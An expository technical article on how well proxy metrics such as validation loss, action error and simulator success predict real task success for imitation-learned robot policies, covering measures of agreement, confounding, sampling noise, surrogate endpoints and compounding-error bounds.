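# Proxy metrics for imitation-learned policies and how well they track task success

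## How imitation-learned policies are trained and judged

Imitation learning is a family of methods for producing a control program, called a policy, from recorded examples of somebody doing a task. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps observations (camera images, joint angles, the text so far) to actions (motor targets, a steering angle, the next word). The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning. Training adjusts the network's weights until its output for each recorded observation is close to what the demonstrator did. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen et al., 2020) traces the method in driving back to ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's shallow network, which predicted the steering angle from camera and radar images and kept a car in its lane on public roads. Robot arms and language models now learn from demonstrations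 in much the same way.

Imitation-learned policies are meant to complete tasks. Counting completed tasks requires running the policy, which is slow and, in traffic, dangerous, so developers usually judge it by a proxy, a substitute quantity that is easier to measure. How much developers can trust a proxy depends on what the policy learned and on what counts as success.

### A ball, a basket and some notation

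One small task can illustrate most of the definitions. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained several policies to pick up a green felt ball and drop it in a basket, leaving two red balls alone. The robot was an SO-101, an arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations by moving a "leader" arm by hand while a "follower" arm on the table copied it. The demonstrations averaged 17 seconds, or 514 frames at 30 frames per second.

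Write $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$: here, two camera images and six joint positions, counting the gripper as a joint. The action $a_t$ is a set of six target positions, which the motors then try to reach. (Targets and reached positions differ, and the difference matters. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) uses the leader arm's positions as actions because the gap between leader and follower determines how hard the robot pushes.) A policy with weights $\theta$ is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi^*$ stands for the demonstrator's own way of acting, which nobody can write down. The demonstrations form a dataset $D$ of pairs $(o, a)$, and behaviour cloning looks for the weights

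$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(o,a)\in D} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o),\, a\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the policy's action and the recorded one, for instance their absolute difference.

A rollout is one run in which the policy acts and its own actions determine what it observes next. The horizon $T$ is the maximum number of steps in a rollout. Cowling's arm runs at 30 steps per second with a 30-second limit, so $T = 900$. Let $Y = 1$ if the rollout meets the stated criterion for completing the task and $Y = 0$ otherwise. The success rate is $S(\pi) = \Pr(Y = 1)$ over the starting conditions the tester has chosen. A tester who sees $k$ successes in $n$ rollouts estimates it as $\hat S = k/n$.

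A policy's measured success rate depends on the success criterion and the starting conditions. Cowling counts a success only if the green ball is in the basket within 30 seconds, so a ball still in the gripper when time runs out is a failure. Looser wording can lead evaluators to disagree. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called it a failure and the third called it a success. People make mistakes even with a precise criterion. When Cowling checked the scoring sheet against the recordings, 27 of 1,340 entries needed correction.

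Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five initial layouts. Both policies always succeeded from three layouts and mostly failed from a fourth, so an unlucky draw of layouts could have made either policy look much better than the other. On four of the layouts, one policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials before the lab was reorganised and in none of 8 afterwards. A success rate therefore depends on the test set-up as well as the policy, and a proxy for success predicts it for a particular set-up.

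An action chunk is a short sequence of future actions that the policy predicts at once. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the policy processes a new observation. A checkpoint is the saved state of the policy's weights at one point in training. Cowling's longer runs last 100,000 training steps with a checkpoint every 10,000, so each run produces ten candidate policies, and someone has to choose which one to run on the robot.

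### Three kinds of policy

Regression policies output actions directly, and the training loss is the distance to the demonstrated actions. One example is ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), introduced in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*. Regression works poorly when several different actions would succeed. If half the demonstrators pass a red ball on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the ball. *X-DiffVLA* (2026) describes this tendency to learn the mean, which the hardware may be unable to execute, and contrasts it with diffusion, which can represent several separate options. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) brought diffusion to robot control. Training adds random noise $\varepsilon^k$ of strength $k$ to a demonstrated chunk $A$, and the network learns to predict the noise, with loss $\|\varepsilon_\theta(A^{(k)}; o, k) - \varepsilon^k\|^2$.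 At run time the policy starts from pure noise and removes it over repeated passes until an action sequence remains. Flow matching is similar, but the network learns the direction from the noisy chunk to the clean one. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) attach an "action head" to a large network pretrained on images and text. The name describes only the pretrained network, and the heads that *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares use discrete tokens, direct regression or flow matching. The three kinds of policy therefore overlap, and the two VLAs in Cowling's experiments, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, are also flow-matching policies.

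| Policy | What the training loss compares | Actions predicted / executed per chunk | Seconds of motion per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | predicted and demonstrated actions | 100 / 100 | 3.3 |
| Diffusion Policy | predicted and added noise | 48 / 24 | 0.8 |
| SmolVLA | predicted and true direction to the clean chunk | 50 / 50 | 1.7 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | predicted and true direction to the clean chunk | 50 / 50 | 1.7 |

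ACT's loss measures error in the actions themselves, while the other losses in the table measure how well a policy repairs a deliberately corrupted demonstration, so loss values from different rows are not on the same scale. The policies also take in new camera images at very different rates. In a full 900-step rollout, ACT does so nine times and Diffusion Policy 38 times.

### Open loop and closed loop

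Developers can score a policy with open-loop or closed-loop evaluation. In open-loop evaluation, the policy receives recorded observations, and developers compare its outputs with the recorded actions without executing those outputs. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy controls a real or simulated robot or car, and developers score what happens.

Two open-loop scores serve as the default in robot learning. Validation loss is the policy's own training objective computed on demonstrations kept out of training. Action error is the distance between the actions the policy finally outputs and the demonstrator's. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, a companion study on the same arm, computes it as a mean absolute error:

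$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{NHJ} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \left| \hat a_{i,h,j} - a_{i,h,j} \right|$$

$N$ is the number of recorded frames scored, $H$ is the number of steps the robot would execute before the policy receives a new observation, and $J = 6$ is the number of joints. Action errors are strictly comparable only between policies with the same $H$, because errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts, and $H$ ranges from 24 to 100 in the table above.

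Open-loop scores have an obvious weakness, which Tampuu and colleagues point out for driving: several responses to a situation may be equally correct, and similarity to one expert's choice is then an unfair test. A less obvious weakness concerns which situations enter the score at all. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, supply the notation. Let $s$ be the state of the world (where the arm and the balls are) and let $d_\pi$ be the average distribution of states over the $T$ steps when policy $\pi$ is in control. Then $d_{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of states in the demonstrations. What a developer would like to be small, and what behaviour cloning makes small, are respectively

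$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big].$$

The loss is the same in both, but the states differ. This difference between $d_{\pi^*}$ and $d_\pi$ is called covariate shift, or often distribution shift in driving research. Suppose the gripper comes down a centimetre to one side and nudges the ball towards the table's edge. A careful operator never did that, so no recorded frame contains the resulting scene, and the policy's response to it was neither trained nor tested on held-out data. Tampuu and colleagues point out that if an expert driver always stayed near the centre of the lane, the data contain no example of recovering from the side. Errors compound because one poor action can lead to unfamiliar states, which can lead to further poor actions.

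Recordings alone are not enough to compute $d_\pi$, the distribution of states that the policy visits. Ross and colleagues note that the dynamics of a real system are unknown and complex, so one can only sample from $d_\pi$ by executing the policy, as closed-loop evaluation on the real robot does.

### What a rollout costs

Sampling from $d_\pi$ requires a robot, a clear table and usually a person. Cowling says each rollout takes minutes of attention and a reset by hand. Timed figures are somewhat lower. In the ball task, a rollout takes up to 30 seconds, and the operator needs another 20 seconds to put the balls back. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with a standardised reset procedure, averaged 11.2 minutes for ten trials, or 67 seconds each. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), in which one operator watched three robot cells at once, estimates in retrospect that resetting and scoring took about 10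 seconds of active work per rollout.

Cowling saved 700 intermediate checkpoints from 70 training runs. Testing each one with ten rollouts would require 7,000 rollouts. At 50 seconds per rollout, that would take 97 hours, with someone on hand to replace the felt balls. Cowling tested only the final checkpoints on the robot and scored all 700 intermediate checkpoints on held-out demonstrations.

Automation may reduce the human work in evaluation. AutoEval, a 2025 system, resets the scene and detects success automatically on one robot. Most real-robot benchmarks still depend on people. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) observes that even when a benchmark tightly specifies its starting states, a person has to set up the scene before every rollout, and that spreading the work over many laboratories raises throughput without reducing the work each rollout takes.

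The other half of the cost is statistical. A rollout yields one bit. If rollouts are independent and the true success rate is $p$, the standard error of the estimate from $n$ of them is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10}} \approx 0.158.$$

Ten rollouts of a policy that succeeds half the time give an estimated success rate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. If five of the ten succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 24% to 76%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so reducing it to 5 points takes 100 rollouts, and separating a 50% policy from a 60% one by two standard errors takes about 200 rollouts of each. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), manipulation researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 rollouts.

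Cowling checked the arithmetic experimentally by testing the same checkpoint twice, in twelve pairs of ten-rollout blocks. The success counts within each pair differed by 2 on average, and 40 of 120 placements changed outcome, compared with 44 expected if rollouts were independent. On that basis, two policies with ten rollouts each need to differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found similar uncertainty with slightly more data. One pancake-flipping policy succeeded 15 times in 18 and another 11 times in 17, and they estimate an 11% probability that the apparently worse policy is the better one.

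By comparison, a held-out score looks very attractive. Cowling's score covers 13,372 frames and is precise to a few percent. Computing it takes about three minutes for an ACT checkpoint and most of an hour on a graphics card for a $\pi_{0.5}$ checkpoint, but nobody has to supervise the run.

### The proxies and the decisions they serve

The candidates run from those that need only a file of demonstrations to those that need a whole substitute world:

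1. Validation loss and action error measure how closely a policy matches held-out demonstrations, averaged over all their frames.
2. Restricted action error applies the same comparison only to the moments on which the task depends, such as the closing of the gripper.
3. The action predictability ratio divides the error in predicting the expert's next action from its past actions by the same error for the policy's rollouts, as a test for copycat behaviour, in which a policy repeats or extends its previous actions instead of responding to what it observes.
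4. State comparisons, action sensitivity and value estimates look past the match between two actions to the states that follow, to the effect of small disturbances, and to the predicted chance of success.
5. Trajectory error, common in driving, is the distance between the path a policy plans and the path a human driver took.
6. Success in a simulator is a closed-loop score in a substitute world, which may be hand-built or, as in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), a learned model that predicts the next camera frames from the policy's actions.
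7. For language models trained on demonstrations, the usual proxy is the loss on held-out text, which corresponds to validation loss for a robot.

Developers use proxy metrics to make four decisions, some of which require more of the metric than others. Deciding when to stop training requires a metric that levels off when the policy stops improving. Choosing which checkpoint to keep requires distinguishing versions of one network that may differ very little. Choosing between designs, such as ACT and $\pi_{0.5}$, or 50 demonstrations and 200, requires comparing policies whose losses may not share a scale. Deciding whether to deploy a policy requires knowing how well it performs in absolute terms as well as how it ranks, because the best of ten checkpoints may still fail half the time.

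## What it means for a proxy to be valid

A proxy is valid for a decision if judging policies by it leads to much the same choice as judging them by their success rates. A proxy can therefore be valid for one decision but not another. There are several ways to measure its agreement with success.

### Measures of agreement

Take $K$ policies. Let $S_i$ be the true success rate of policy $i$ and $q_i$ its proxy score, signed so that higher is better. (An action error therefore gets a minus sign here. Published tables usually leave the sign alone, so a good error metric has a correlation with success near -1.)

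Absolute accuracy is how close $q_i$ is to $S_i$. It only makes sense when the proxy is itself a success rate, such as one measured in a simulator. The usual summary is the mean absolute error, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_i |q_i - S_i|$. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical robot policies in a learned simulator, instead reports the mean bias error. This omits the absolute value, so overestimates and underestimates cancel.

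Linear correlation, or Pearson's $r$, measures how nearly the points $(q_i, S_i)$ fall on a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (q_i - \bar q)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (q_i - \bar q)^2 \, \sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}}$$

Rank correlation, or Spearman's $\rho$, is the same formula applied to the policies' ranks. Selection regret is the success rate a developer gives up by running the policy with the best proxy score:

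$$\text{regret} = \max_i S_i - S_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i q_i$$

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru et al., 2020) also uses a less strict version of regret. The developer runs the few highest-scoring policies in the real environment and keeps the best, and regret is the remaining gap between that policy and the best one available.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, argue that neither correlation is enough. Pearson's $r$ drops when the relationship is curved, even if the order is perfect, and it swings on trivial differences when all the policies perform about equally. Spearman's $\rho$ treats every misordering alike, whether the two policies succeed 50% and 51% of the time or 10% and 90%. Their alternative is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights each misordered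 pair by the real gap between the two policies:

$$V_{ij} = |S_i - S_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(q_i < q_j) \neq (S_i < S_j)\big], \qquad \text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max_{j} V_{ij}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the proxy and the real results order the pair differently and 0 otherwise. Each policy contributes its worst misordering to the MMRV, and an MMRV of 0 means that no pair is misordered.

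Four invented policies show how far these measures can come apart. Suppose two simulators, X and Y, give the following success rates.

| Policy | True success | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| D | 90% | 75% | 35% |

| Measure | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 8.75 points | 26.25 points |
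| Mean bias error | +1.25 points | -16.25 points |
| Pearson's $r$ | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Selection regret | 30 points | 0 |
| MMRV | 0.15 | 0.025 |

Simulator X scores well on most rows, but a developer who relies on it will choose policy C over D and lose 30 points of success. Its correlation is high because it separates the two worst policies from the two best, which accounts for most of the variation in the data but doesn't help the developer choose between C and D. Simulator Y's estimates are far from the true success rates, so a developer using it to decide whether D is ready for deployment would reject a policy that succeeds nine times in ten. It still correctly picks D as the best of the four. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the point that scores used to choose among candidate policies need not match true performance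 as long as they rank the policies well. If the developer can test the top two candidates on the robot, simulator X has no regret either.

Correlation and regret can also disagree in real comparisons. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored five simulated robot policies that differed in the size of the action head. Error averaged over whole demonstrations had a Pearson correlation of -0.75 with success, while error restricted to the critical moments had a weaker correlation of -0.60. Both had a rank correlation of -0.70. But selecting by whole-demonstration error would have given a success rate 2.92 percentage points below the best policy's, while selecting by the restricted error would have matched the best policy. Five policies are too few to establish which metric selects better in general, but this example shows that reporting a correlation is a poor substitute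 for reporting regret.

### Correlation from a common cause

All of these measures are calculated on a particular set of policies, and the choice of policies can produce a high correlation on its own. Suppose a lab trains four policies at each of three dataset sizes, changing only the random seed within each size, and records each policy's action error in degrees and its true success rate.

| Demonstrations | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
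|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.5°, 10% | 8.5°, 30% | 9.5°, 10% | 9.5°, 30% |
| 100 | 6.5°, 40% | 6.5°, 60% | 7.5°, 40% | 7.5°, 60% |
| 200 | 4.5°, 70% | 4.5°, 90% | 5.5°, 70% | 5.5°, 90% |

Over all twelve policies, error and success have a Pearson correlation of -0.89 and a rank correlation of -0.91. Within any row the correlation is exactly zero. With 200 demonstrations, for example, the two policies at 4.5° average 80% success, and so do the two at 5.5°. More data lowers the error and raises the success rate, and that alone produces the overall correlation. Action error therefore wouldn't help a developer choose among the four policies in the bottom row. It would help them choose correctly between 50 and 200 demonstrations, but so would counting the demonstrations. Cowling found this pattern on a real arm, where action error correlated with success no more strongly than the number of training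 episodes did, and not at all among policies trained on the same episodes.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 image classification networks to see which of some 40 measures predict how well a network handles new images. They note that the same correlation between a measure and performance can arise in two ways. Changing a training setting may change the measure, which in turn accounts for the change in performance, or the setting may change both while the measure contributes nothing. They imagine a measure that captures a network's depth perfectly and is random between networks of equal depth. Among their networks, this measure would reach an overall Kendall's $\tau$ (a rank correlation based on counting correctly ordered pairs) of 0.362.

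Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to compute $\tau$ only within small groups of networks that differ in a single setting, then average over the groups and the settings. This lowers the depth measure's score to 0.11. The procedure also gives a separate result for each setting, so a researcher can learn that a measure is informative when, say, batch size varies but useless when depth does. A robot lab could similarly report the correlation within each data budget and each architecture as well as the pooled correlation. Jiang and colleagues call their method only a small step towards establishing causes, which seems right, because holding the known settings fixed does not control for a common cause that nobody recorded.

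### Noise in the measured success rate

The correlations above use true success rates, which nobody has. A researcher has only the estimates $\hat S_i$, and their sampling error pulls correlations towards zero. If that error, $\varepsilon$, is unrelated to the proxy, then

$$\text{corr}(q, \hat S) = \text{corr}(q, S) \cdot \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(S)}{\text{Var}(S) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)}}$$

Suppose the true success rates have a standard deviation of 0.10 and lie near 0.5, and the lab gives each policy ten rollouts. The variance of the true rates is $0.10^2 = 0.01$. The variance of the sampling error is $0.5 \times 0.5 / 10 = 0.025$, two and a half times as large. A perfect proxy, with $\text{corr}(q, S) = 1$, then has an expected correlation with the measurements of about

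$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.025}} \approx 0.53$$

Twenty rollouts per policy raise this ceiling to 0.67, and a hundred raise it to 0.89. The 0.53 figure is also only the long-run value. In a study of ten policies, the correlation for this perfect proxy would usually be between roughly -0.1 and 0.9, so an unlucky lab could easily conclude that the proxy was worthless.

The spread of the policies' success rates matters as much as the number of rollouts. If the policies range from near-useless to near-perfect, with a standard deviation of 0.30, the ceiling on the correlation with ten rollouts is about 0.92. Two studies of equally good proxies can therefore report correlations of 0.53 and 0.92 because one compared similar policies and the other included some very poor ones. A researcher can in principle estimate the noise-free correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling,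 but with few policies the estimate is unstable and can exceed 1.

This creates an awkward trade-off. Computing correlations within a data budget guards against a common cause, but policies within a budget tend to be similar, which is exactly when noise does most damage. In the invented table above, the true success rates within each row have a standard deviation of 0.10. So even a proxy that ordered the four seeds perfectly would have an expected correlation of only about 0.53 with ten-rollout measurements in the middle row. A within-budget correlation near zero, from ten rollouts per policy, is weak evidence that a proxy is useless. (It is also no evidence that the proxy works, and the burden of proof should probably fall on whoever wants to skip the rollouts.)

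By contrast, noise inflates measured regret. If ten policies all succeed half the time, true regret is zero whichever one a developer picks. But after ten rollouts each, the policy with the most successes will have 7.4 on average, and a policy chosen without looking at the results will have 5, so measured regret will average about 24 percentage points. Studies that report regret need either many rollouts or a fresh set of rollouts for the apparent winner.

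### From tested policies to a new one

A developer who has done all this carefully still wants to use the proxy on a policy that has never touched the robot. The reasoning goes:

1. Track record: among the policies tested so far, the proxy tracked success.
2. Resemblance: the new policy is like those policies in the respects that made the proxy track success.
3. Conclusion: the proxy will rank the new policy correctly.

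Common causes and noisy measurements affect how far a proxy's track record can be trusted, and more rollouts and better-designed comparisons can strengthen that evidence. But no number of rollouts of the old policies can establish that a new policy resembles them, because the new policy is outside the sample. Developers often want the proxy precisely because the new policy differs from the old ones. Jiang and colleagues warn that conclusions from an artificial collection of models may not apply to typical ones.

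Medical researchers have argued about this step for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome that matters, such as death, because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition: a surrogate is a response for which a test of "no difference between the treatments" is also a valid test of "no difference in the true outcome". To make this checkable he set out criteria. He wrote them for failure rates over time, but they are easier to read for a single yes-or-no outcome $Y$, surrogate $Q$ and treatment $Z$:

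$$\Pr(Y \mid Q, Z) = \Pr(Y \mid Q) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr(Y \mid Q) \neq \Pr(Y)$$

The inequality requires only that the surrogate predict the outcome. The much more demanding equality requires that, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction. A further condition rules out treatments that change the surrogate in ways that happen to cancel out in average risk.

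The equality fails if a treatment affects the outcome by a pathway that bypasses the surrogate. A measurement is therefore a surrogate only for comparing particular treatments. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to do so when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

For a robot, $Z$ is a design choice, $Q$ is the action error and $Y$ is completing the task. The equality requires policies with the same action error to succeed equally often, whatever their design. Suppose a lab replaces its policy with a much larger network that has slightly lower action error but takes half a second longer to produce each chunk of actions. The arm now acts on stale images and misses the ball. The delay affects task success but not the held-out action error, and if every earlier policy was fast, the proxy's track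 record would not reveal the problem.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard example of a proxy that resembled the true outcome but failed, with fatal results. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death, and several drugs suppress the extra beats. The trial tested whether suppressing them would save lives. It randomised only patients in whom one of the drugs had already suppressed the extra beats, so every treated patient had responded as desired on the proxy. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the summary in Journal Watch (1991). The investigators had stopped both drugs early because of the excess deaths.

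In Prentice's terms, the inequality held because extra beats did predict death. The equality failed because a patient whose extra beats a drug had suppressed did not have the same risk of death as a patient who had few to begin with. The evidence for the proxy came from patients whose hearts differed, but it was used to judge the effect of a drug. A robotics lab extrapolates in a similar way when it validates a proxy on checkpoints that differ in training time and then applies it to a new architecture.

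Researchers disagree about how far to rely on Prentice's equality. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls its main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that the criteria are hard to verify and match Prentice's definition only when the endpoints are binary. Prentice himself was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates. He cited a large prevention trial that produced important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

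He suggested, however, that data on both the surrogate and the outcome can test the equality for one set of treatments, and that an account of the mechanism can then support using the surrogate for closely related ones. Developers will rarely be able to prove the equality, but they can use similar reasoning. Before relying on a proxy for a new policy, they can list what the new design changes and check whether any of those changes could affect success without affecting the proxy.

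### Success rate as a proxy

The success rate, used so far as the ground truth for checking other metrics, is itself a proxy for something broader, the competence someone wants from the robot. A binary score omits much of what an observer would notice. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded two rollouts of the same policy pushing a bowl across a table, both of which succeeded and so score 1. In one, the robot touched the bowl almost at once and finished in 4 seconds. In the other, it first waved back and forth above the bowl and took 15 seconds.

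Failures also differ in ways that a success rate doesn't capture. One of the pancake policies succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, and mostly failed at lifting it afterwards. In another test, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts. The first mostly failed by missing or dropping the bar. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it then moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. A person working next to the robot might strongly prefer one policy to the other. The success criterion also ignored collisions with other objects, so knocking things over on the way to the tray would not have counted against a policy.

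Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the exact success criterion, the number of attempts as well as the success rate, when the tests were run, and the starting conditions. They also recommend a checklist of subgoals and a description of how the policy failed. To compare policies, they advise alternating them within one session, with an evaluator who does not know which is running. These practices also matter for validating proxies. For example, a proxy that predicts whether the robot will grasp the bar could look useless when judged only against overall success if most failures happen at the tray.

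The test set-up also includes conditions that a developer may overlook, such as execution speed. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, varied this speed for a simulated humanoid that picks up a small parcel, turns it through 90 degrees and inserts it into a receptacle with 10 mm of clearance on each side. They collected 297 successful demonstrations from a scripted expert at speeds from half to twice the nominal one, changing the speed only in the phases after the initial grasp. They then trained an ACT policy on these demonstrations and ran both the policy and the expert from the same 100 starting conditions at each speed.

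At nominal speed, the expert and the ACT policy each succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials. At double speed, which was within the range of the demonstrations, the expert succeeded 84 times and the policy 53. In 35 of the policy's 47 failures, the parcel ended up misaligned in the receptacle. Two more ACT policies, identical except for their random initial weights, also lost more than the expert between nominal and double speed, falling from 70% to 36% and from 62% to 14%.

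Nominal success can itself be evaluated as a proxy for success at double speed. The study has five learned policies: the three ACT networks, a Diffusion Policy, and one trained with DAgger, a method that adds expert labels for states the learner reaches. Across the five, the rank correlation between nominal and double-speed success is 0.70. Selection regret is one point, because the ACT policy with the perfect nominal score had only one fewer success at double speed than the Diffusion Policy, which was best. But nominal success overstates success at double speed by 29 points on average. It was therefore adequate for choosing among these policies, but 100 successes in 100 nominal trials would not justify promising a customer a robot that is both fast and reliable.

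Nominal success would also have misled anyone deciding whether to collect more data. When Enwerem and colleagues retrained their best ACT configuration on 50, 100 and all 297 demonstrations, nominal success rose from 27% to 44% to 100%, while success at double speed went from 46% to 44% to 53%. These results come from one simulated task, with policies that receive exact object positions instead of camera images, so the size of the effect may differ on a real arm.

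## Why small action errors can produce task failure

An exact copy of the demonstrator would succeed exactly as often as the demonstrator, but how often a near-copy succeeds depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose a task takes $T = 300$ steps, which is ten seconds at 30 steps per second, and a policy picks the demonstrator's action 99% of the time. Suppose also, for now, that the demonstrator always succeeds and that there are only a few possible actions, so each choice is either right or wrong.

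A policy with an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 300 steps makes three mistakes per rollout on average. If every mistake is fatal, it succeeds in $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, of rollouts. If it can undo every mistake in time, it always succeeds. If each mistake has a probability $f$ of being fatal, the success rate is $(1 - 0.01f)^{300}$.

| Probability that a mistake is fatal | Success rate |
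|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 1% | 97% |
| 0 | 100% |

Even when every mistake is fatal, the success rate also depends on how the mistakes are distributed. On a 300-step task, a policy that errs at the same three steps every time has a 1% error rate and never succeeds. Another policy could have the same error rate by getting every step wrong in one demonstration out of 100 and every step right in the rest, and it would succeed 99% of the time. A held-out error of 1% is therefore compatible with almost any success rate.

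### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from small errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's in states the expert visits, averaged over the steps of a demonstration. The bound follows in four steps.

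1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the error rate at step $t$ of a demonstration. These rates average to $\varepsilon$, so they sum to $T\varepsilon$.
2. Imagine the policy and the expert starting from the same state and meeting the same random events. Until the policy's first mistake, both pass through identical states. The first mistake therefore happens in a state that the expert also reaches, and the probability that it happens at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$.
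3. After that mistake, the policy may be in states that the demonstrations never contained, where $\varepsilon$ gives no information about its behaviour. In the worst case, it pays the full cost of 1 at each of the $T - t + 1$ steps from $t$ onwards, while the expert would have paid nothing.
4. Multiplying the probability of a first mistake at each step by the worst cost that can follow, and adding up, gives

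$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

If the errors are spread evenly over the task, the middle expression is about half of $T^2\varepsilon$. It approaches $T^2\varepsilon$ only if the errors cluster at the start, when each has the most time left to cause harm.

The argument assumes a deterministic expert, so each state has one correct action. All other actions count equally as errors, however close they are to the correct one. The rate $\varepsilon$ is the true error rate over the expert's states, and a held-out set gives only an estimate of it. The total cost can't exceed $T$, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/T$, or 0.33% for a 300-step task.

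For a task with a pass-or-fail criterion, the only cost is a single charge of 1 for failing. The most that a first mistake can cost is then 1 instead of $T$, and the same argument gives

$$S(\pi) \;\ge\; S(\pi^*) - T\varepsilon.$$

To guarantee a success rate within 10 percentage points of the demonstrator's on a 300-step task, a developer would need an error rate of one frame in 3,000, or one wrong frame in every ten demonstrations.

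The quadratic growth can actually occur and is not just the result of a pessimistic proof. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The formula for its expected mistakes matches a chain of yes-or-no outputs in which one mistake inverts all later outputs until another mistake inverts them back. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 300$, the model makes 3 mistakes on average when it is given the correct previous item each time, and about 126 when it is given its own previous output.

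### Expert labels on the learner's own states

Demonstrations lack correct actions for the states that follow a mistake, so Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to collect them. A developer trains a policy on the demonstrations and runs it. The expert then supplies the correct action for every state the policy visited. The developer adds those labelled states to the dataset, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process, finally keeping the policy that did best in validation.

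The corresponding bound uses a different error rate, $\varepsilon_\pi$, measured on the states the policy itself visits. It also introduces a measure of recoverability, $u$, which is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof imagines a series of hybrid runs in which the policy acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes the task. With $t = 0$ the expert does everything, and with $t = T$ the policy does. Two neighbouring hybrids differ in only one decision, which the policy makes in a state it reached by its own actions. On average over the steps, this decision is wrong with probability $\varepsilon_\pi$, and it adds at most $u$ when it is. Adding up the $T$ differences gives

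$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_\pi.$$

In a pass-or-fail task, $u$ is the largest drop in the expert's chance of success that one wrong action can cause. If a nudged ball usually stays within reach, $u$ might be 0.01, and a 1% error rate over 300 steps then lowers the success rate by at most 3 percentage points. If a nudged ball always rolls off the table, $u$ is 1, and at the same error rate the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. Expert labels can't teach a policy to recover from permanent mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves more generally that, in the worst case, algorithms that query the expert during training do no better than behaviour cloning.

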